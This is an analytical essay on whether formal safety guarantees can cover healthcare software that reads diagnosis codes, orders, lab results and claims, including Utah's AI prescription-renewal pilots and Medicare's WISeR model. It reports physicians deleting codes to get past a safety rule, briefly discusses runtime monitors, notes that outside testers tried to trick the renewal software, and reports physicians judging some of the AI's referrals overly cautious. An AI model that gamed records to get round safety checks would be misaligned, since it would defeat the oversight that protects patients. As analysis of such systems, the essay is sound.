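A safety rule gives people a reason to change the codes it depends on. According to Stewart and colleagues, a kidney-disease code in a British general practice can already trigger warnings against anti-inflammatory painkillers. If such a warning blocked the prescription, and a physician thought a short course would be fine for a patient in pain, deleting the code might be the quickest way to prescribe it.

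*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of behaviour as a game. One player, Jury, chooses a rule for classifying people. The other, Contestant, knows the rule and can change their own data at some cost to get a better result. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original data, so it has to choose a rule that works well after Contestant has responded. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the costs of changing data can take any form, finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, under standard assumptions.

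In the illustrative clinic, the rule blocks the painkiller for 120 patients with kidney disease. If physicians delete the code for 30 of them to get the prescription through, violations rise from 80 to 110, an increase of more than a third. Sensitivity falls only from 60% to 57%, because the deletions are concentrated among patients whose code blocked a prescription. Researchers running a new validation study could easily mistake that change for chance. Some of the 30 prescriptions might be sound clinical decisions, but the deleted codes would also be missing for every other rule that uses them.

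Keeping the rule secret would not solve the problem. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people try to improve their results even when they don't know the rule, and physicians would discover this one the first time it blocked an order. The same paper represents the possible changes as a network, with a link from one set of data to another if a person can change the first into the second. For health records, this suggests relying on data that are hard to change. Deleting a code may take one click, while altering a laboratory result would usually mean falsifying it. A verifier could check the rule against every record that a physician could reach by permitted edits. The signed override that Zheng and colleagues propose would be a better design, because nobody would need to delete a true code.

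Juan Perdomo and colleagues later studied the more general case, where using a model changes the data it is later given, and called it performative prediction. They show that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. A hospital could do something similar by measuring its coding errors after introducing the rule, verifying the rule again with the new table, and repeating until the table stops changing.

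Incentives can have a large effect on what goes into patients' records. From 2006 to 2015, a national scheme paid British general practices for kidney care, measured partly by the share of patients on the kidney-disease register who had a recent urine protein test in their notes. Stewart and colleagues report that in England this share fell from 80.2% in the last year of payments to 40.2% the year after. The practices were responding to money rather than a safety rule, but an error table made before the payments ended might have been badly out of date within a year.

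The effect can also be beneficial. If the rule asks for a blood test and the physician then codes the disease the test reveals, sensitivity rises. Dalrymple and colleagues give a harmful example from road safety, in which self-driving cars' good record over a million miles may stop being informative if other drivers become more aggressive around them. They conclude that designers of powerful AI should assume conditions will shift.

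### Does a guarantee need complete data?

A model of the future needs a starting point, which for a medical system includes the patient's current condition. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann quotes and answers an objection from Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs about the world would require "sufficiently detailed and complete initial conditions data", which he doesn't expect to be available. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this in a footnote, where they write that even a perfect model of physics could not determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which people have to infer from observations.

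Ammann replies that only a deterministic model needs complete data. A model can instead be what she calls a sound overapproximation, which includes everything that could happen, along with some things that couldn't. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. She also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a proof can establish that the probability of an event is at most 1%.

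For the painkiller rule, her reply answers the objection in its broadest form. The clinic needs to know only whether the patient's filtration rate is above a threshold, and it can get that from a blood test without a description of every kidney cell. But the reply works only if the model allows for the possibility that a patient without a code has kidney disease. A program that treats a missing code as proof of healthy kidneys starts from a false assumption, so Dickson's objection applies even though the program needs only one fact about the patient.

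In a comment under Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper originated, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and asks for a demonstration project. Another commenter asks how anyone would construct one for human psychology. Coders are easier to model than people in general, because the model needs only their output, and a code is either present or absent. A model that allows both possibilities for every patient is trivially sound, but making it narrow enough to be useful is hard. The range of results for kidney codes suggests that Hatfield-Dodds is right to doubt that this can be done with codes alone. A useful range is much easier to justify with a blood test.

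Ammann's other defence is a runtime monitor, which compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious policy if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That seems too strict, because a guarantee that depends on an error table is more useful if somebody checks the table.

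If the clinic's monitor only counted kidney codes, the expected count would be about 780 in each new group of 10,000 patients. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 27 in either direction, so the monitor would probably miss 30 deleted codes. A monitor that compared codes with laboratory results would do better, because each patient whose code was deleted could appear on a list of people with a low filtration rate and no code.

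## Which healthcare decisions come closest to having symbolic inputs

The painkiller rule became safer when it used a blood test result instead of a diagnosis code, although both are coded entries in the same record. A diagnosis code refers to the patient's body through somebody's statement about it, while a test result refers to a blood sample. A prescription refers to what the pharmacy should supply, and a code on a bill may only need to refer to the bill. Healthcare decisions can be sorted into four groups by what their inputs refer to.

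| Decisions about | The program reads | A solver could prove that | The proof does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Codes on the submitted bill | The program applies the payment rules to every possible bill | Whether the bill is true |
| Orders | Drug, dose and schedule in the order system | No forbidden dose or combination gets through | Drugs from elsewhere, and drugs the patient never takes |
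| Measurements | Laboratory results and device readings | No order breaks a limit or goes out without a recent result | Whether the value belongs to this patient and still holds |
| Diagnoses, allergies and history | Entries based on what people said | The program follows the rule for every possible record | Whether the patient has the condition |

### Claims

Before Medicare pays a bill, software compares it with published tables known as claim edits. One table lists pairs of procedures that Medicare won't normally pay for together. Keyhole removal of the appendix (44970) already includes a look around the abdomen, so a surgeon can't also bill for a diagnostic keyhole examination (49320) in the same operation. Another table sets the maximum units of a service that one patient could plausibly receive in a day. The grouper that assigns hospital stays to DRGs also applies explicit rules to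 codes, and Medicare publishes those rules in full.

The input to these programs is the submitted code itself. If the bill for the woman with the "probable" embolism contains I26.99, the input is I26.99 whether or not she has an embolism. The record *r* and the state *s* are therefore identical. A verifier could prove that the grouper assigns every possible claim to exactly one DRG, or that a hospital's version of the grouper always gives the same answer as Medicare's. With two copies of the rules, it could also check whether adding a diagnosis ever lowers the payment.

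A proof would fully establish that the software processed a claim correctly, but not that the claim is true. For many pairs of procedures, a biller can get past the edit by adding a two-character modifier, which declares that the services were separate. The software can check that the modifier is present but not that the declaration is accurate. People rarely check its accuracy either, since Medicare's contractors review only a small percentage of claims before payment, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of Senate proceedings.

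### Orders

A prescription in a hospital's order system is an instruction. If it calls for 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, the pharmacy will try to supply exactly that. The prescription is similar to the DNA sequence in Omohundro's example, where the symbols determine what the machine makes. A rule that blocks naproxen whenever there is an active order for apixaban, an anticoagulant, also uses better information than one that looks for Z79.01, because it doesn't depend on anyone coding the patient's anticoagulant use.

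The order system doesn't include the ibuprofen a patient bought in a supermarket, or the apixaban a cardiologist in another network prescribed. Surescripts, which shares prescription histories between American pharmacies and clinicians, fills some of these gaps. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a prescription can still look active in the dispensing data after a doctor has stopped the drug at a recent visit. The patient may also have collected the tablets and never taken them. Her risk of bleeding depends on what she takes, and neither system records that.

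Many order checks also need information beyond the orders themselves. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking it daily by mistake. It would be worth proving that a program always refuses a daily order except for cancer, since some cancer treatments use methotrexate on consecutive days. To apply that exception, the program has to read a diagnosis. Similarly, a child's dose usually depends on weight, and the limit for metformin depends on kidney function. A program can check some rules, such as a ban on combining two drugs, from the orders alone.

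### Measurements

A potassium result is recorded with a LOINC code, a number, a unit and a time. An instrument produced the number by a documented procedure, and the laboratory regularly tests that instrument on samples with known values. Nothing comparable exists for the judgement behind the diagnosis code N18.4. A missing result is also obvious, unlike a missing diagnosis code, so a rule can block action if there is no potassium result from the past 30 days.

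However, the number describes a sample and may not reflect the condition of the patient the rule is meant to protect. If a nurse mislabels a tube, an accurate result ends up in another patient's record. If red blood cells burst in the tube, they release potassium, and the result is too high even though the instrument worked properly. A correct result from Monday may be misleading by Thursday if the patient has been vomiting since. Some devices are also less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tend to read too high in people with darker skin, so a rule with a fixed threshold protects them less well.

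Automated insulin pumps rely mainly on measurements. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and a controller adjusts the insulin, although in most systems the user still has to announce meals. The sensor's readings lag slightly behind blood glucose and can be too low when the patient lies on the sensor. Engineers can measure these errors and include them in a model, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the aircraft's camera. They also have models of how the body responds to insulin. In 2008 American regulators accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of such controllers. A guarantee based on such a model would be about the patient's glucose, but it would be only as reliable as the model.

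### Diagnoses, allergies and history

For some facts in this group, such as how much pain a patient is in, a statement is the best source because only the patient knows. For others, such as kidney disease, the statement stands in for something a laboratory can measure, so a designer can often use the measurement instead. Many facts fall in between, such as penicillin allergies, which clinics can test for but often don't.

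A diagnosis code can also come from the same system that acts on it. In October 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Expect Fitness, a company that offers exercise therapy for pelvic floor problems. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the software analyses a woman's answers to a questionnaire, assigns her ICD-10 codes, and uses those codes to draft an exercise plan. The planning step has symbolic input, and someone could prove that it never proposes an exercise forbidden for a given code. But the proof wouldn't cover how the software interprets her answers to assign the codes. Physical therapists will review the plans at first.

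### Utah's prescription renewals

An older pilot in Utah lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. The patient photographs a pill bottle or an old label, and image recognition extracts the name, drug and dose. The software checks Surescripts for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient about her condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests, and applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew.

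None of these inputs has to be a diagnosis code. The photograph poses a mild version of the perception problem, because the software can compare what it read with the pharmacy data and send a mismatch to a physician. The interview is harder to check. A patient who doesn't know that her kidneys are failing can't mention it, and the original list of permitted drugs includes diclofenac and celecoxib, painkillers in the same family as naproxen.

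A rule layer could still enforce several of the pilot's limits. Doctronic may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment, or renew controlled substances or drugs outside a list of about 190. These limits concern the order, so a solver could prove that no renewal breaks them if the software has read the existing prescription correctly. The agreement relies on human review and monitoring by other AI models, and doesn't require such a proof.

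Physicians must review every decision for the first 250 patients before it takes effect, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it takes effect. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead gives the initial threshold as 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of the company's physicians.

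In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. So in about 6 of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed a drug before the first physician was ready to. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

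Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so this step could only raise the approval rate. A second review of the 91% that the first physician approved might also have produced some disagreements. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, Utah officials report that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other.

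These results are better evidence about the software's decisions than about its inputs. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug, the software and the physician could both approve a renewal that was wrong for her, just as two coders can agree on I26.99 for a patient without a clot. The state has begun an independent review, which would be more informative if it compared the interviews with full records and laboratory results.

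The state's AI office considered requiring access to those records. Its May memorandum lists information that a full record can contain but a Surescripts history lacks, including creatinine results, blood pressure readings, newly diagnosed kidney disease and a recent pregnancy. But the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who decline both for a reason. The memorandum includes an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could prevent many of them from using the service. The office also argues that conventional renewals are often based on no better information. For example, pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill based on their own records without the prescriber's approval.

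That comparison has limits, some of which the office acknowledges. A local pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know her history, and the emergency refill covers at most 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office also concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which the pilot covers. Its other main argument is that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memorandum it proposes that patients on apixaban have current laboratory values on file before a renewal, and that those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood panel within 30 days of the first refill. These proposals seem sensible, partly because they replace a patient's statement with a measurement that the software can detect is missing.

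In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Besides objecting to the missing data, they argued that a renewal requires clinical reassessment, including a check that the drug still works and the dose is still right. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a good reason during the first phase, but it won't apply in the later phases, when most renewals will reach the pharmacy without a physician's approval.

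In an update from the first months of the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also said that outside testers who tried to trick the software had found potential vulnerabilities. The absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone, since physicians could stop its mistakes.

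Another Utah pilot makes uncertain input more acceptable by limiting what the software can do. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face, scores the acne and prescribes one of eight creams or gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). No formula defines moderate acne in an image, so the perception gap remains. But if every permitted product is fairly harmless for almost any patient, misreading a face does little damage. The same approach could work for coded inputs, because a program that can only choose among low-risk actions needs a less accurate record.

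### Prior authorization in Medicare

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model uses AI to help decide whether to pay for treatments that the government considers prone to overuse. It began in six states on 1 January 2026 and will run until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Providers can ask for approval before treating a patient. If they don't, a technology company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. In Ohio, Innovaccer reviews both the approval requests and the claims, according to CGS Medicare's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*.

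The model's guide for providers lists the procedure codes it covers and, for some services, the ICD-10 codes that count as a reason for treatment. Comparing a request with these lists is a decision about the claim, so a proof could cover it completely. But the codes often don't settle whether Medicare should pay. For example, Medicare doesn't cover keyhole surgery to clean out an arthritic knee if pain is the patient's only complaint. The code M17.9 shows that the patient has arthritis of the knee but not whether the joint also locks, so a person or a program has to read the notes to find out.

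CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. If a company makes inaccurate decisions, CMS can withhold payment or remove the company from the model. According to a Q&A on the website of Warren County, New Jersey, CMS also audits the decisions. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company pays to process each resubmission. These safeguards matter because the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse requests.

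The rule on human review applies only to refusals, so software may be able to approve a request by itself. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to protect patients from losing treatment they need. It does less to protect them from unnecessary operations, one of the harms WISeR is meant to reduce. Still, a mistaken approval usually leaves the patient no worse off than before WISeR, when Medicare would probably have paid without requiring prior approval.

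### When insurers lower the billed code

Private insurers also use software to downcode claims, which means paying for a lower-level code than the one submitted. American physicians bill an office visit with an existing patient at one of five levels. The fourth level, 99214, pays more than the third, 99213. The right level depends on how complex the physician's decisions were or how long the visit took. In one form of downcoding, a program compares the level with the diagnosis codes on the claim and lowers 99214 to 99213 if the diagnoses look too minor. A person might not read the visit notes unless the physician appeals.

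A solver could prove that such a program lowers exactly those claims that meet the insurer's criteria. But the diagnoses don't determine the level of a visit. A physician might spend 35 minutes with a patient whose only listed diagnosis is high blood pressure, because three drugs have failed and she is afraid of a fourth. Although the program's input records the bill exactly, it leaves out much of what happened during the visit. Physicians also have a reason to respond by listing more diagnoses, which would change the codes that every other program reads.

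Hospitals are already responding with their own software. In a Reuters report carried by CNA in March 2026, the chief financial officer of HCA Healthcare, a large hospital chain, describes its AI tools as a response to "growing denial and underpayment activities from the payers". UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest American health insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026. As hospitals use software to propose codes and insurers use it to dispute them, the codes on a claim may depend increasingly on what each side expects the other's software to accept.

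### Do any of these decisions qualify?

There is a good case that claim edits and simple order checks have symbolic inputs. They have the well-defined interfaces that Seshia and colleagues credit for the traditional successes of formal verification. Their rules are finite and their inputs discrete, and for claims the input can't be false in any way that matters to the specification. *The Singapore Consensus* also allows for guarantees that cover only one module of a larger system. On this view, a proof that a program never sends an order for naproxen alongside one for apixaban is a real safety guarantee, even though it doesn't cover ibuprofen that the patient buys at a supermarket.

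These decisions arguably qualify even though each affects a patient. A refused request can delay an operation, and a rejected claim can leave somebody with a bill she can't pay. But if the model had to include every effect on a patient, almost no verified software would qualify. A device driver in a hospital ventilator also affects a patient, and it is still worth proving that the driver never crashes. The opposing view, that none of these decisions qualifies, has some support in the definition of guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation, and a requirement that software follow a payment table correctly hardly meets that description.

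Which healthcare decisions come closest to having symbolic inputs seems to depend on whether the specification is about the record or the patient. For WISeR, a solver can check the requirement "never approve a request whose codes are not on the list" because it is about the record. The requirement "never refuse treatment to a patient who meets Medicare's criteria" is about the patient, so checking it for the knee operation requires knowing whether the patient's knee locks. Both are reasonable requirements for the same software, but meeting one doesn't imply meeting the other.

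A weakness of this answer is that a company can prove the easier specification and advertise the result as a guarantee of safety. The critic who commented under Ammann's post complained of a similar shift to an easier problem. A company can avoid this by stating which kind of specification it has proved and, if it claims to protect patients, how it measured the differences between the record and the patient's actual condition.

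By that standard, claims have the most exact inputs but offer the least protection to patients. Checks on orders and measurements are more promising for patient safety. Their inputs can also be wrong, but a hospital can often measure the error rate by asking patients what they take or by testing a second blood sample. When no instrument can confirm a diagnosis, the hospital may have nothing better to check the code against than another physician's opinion.
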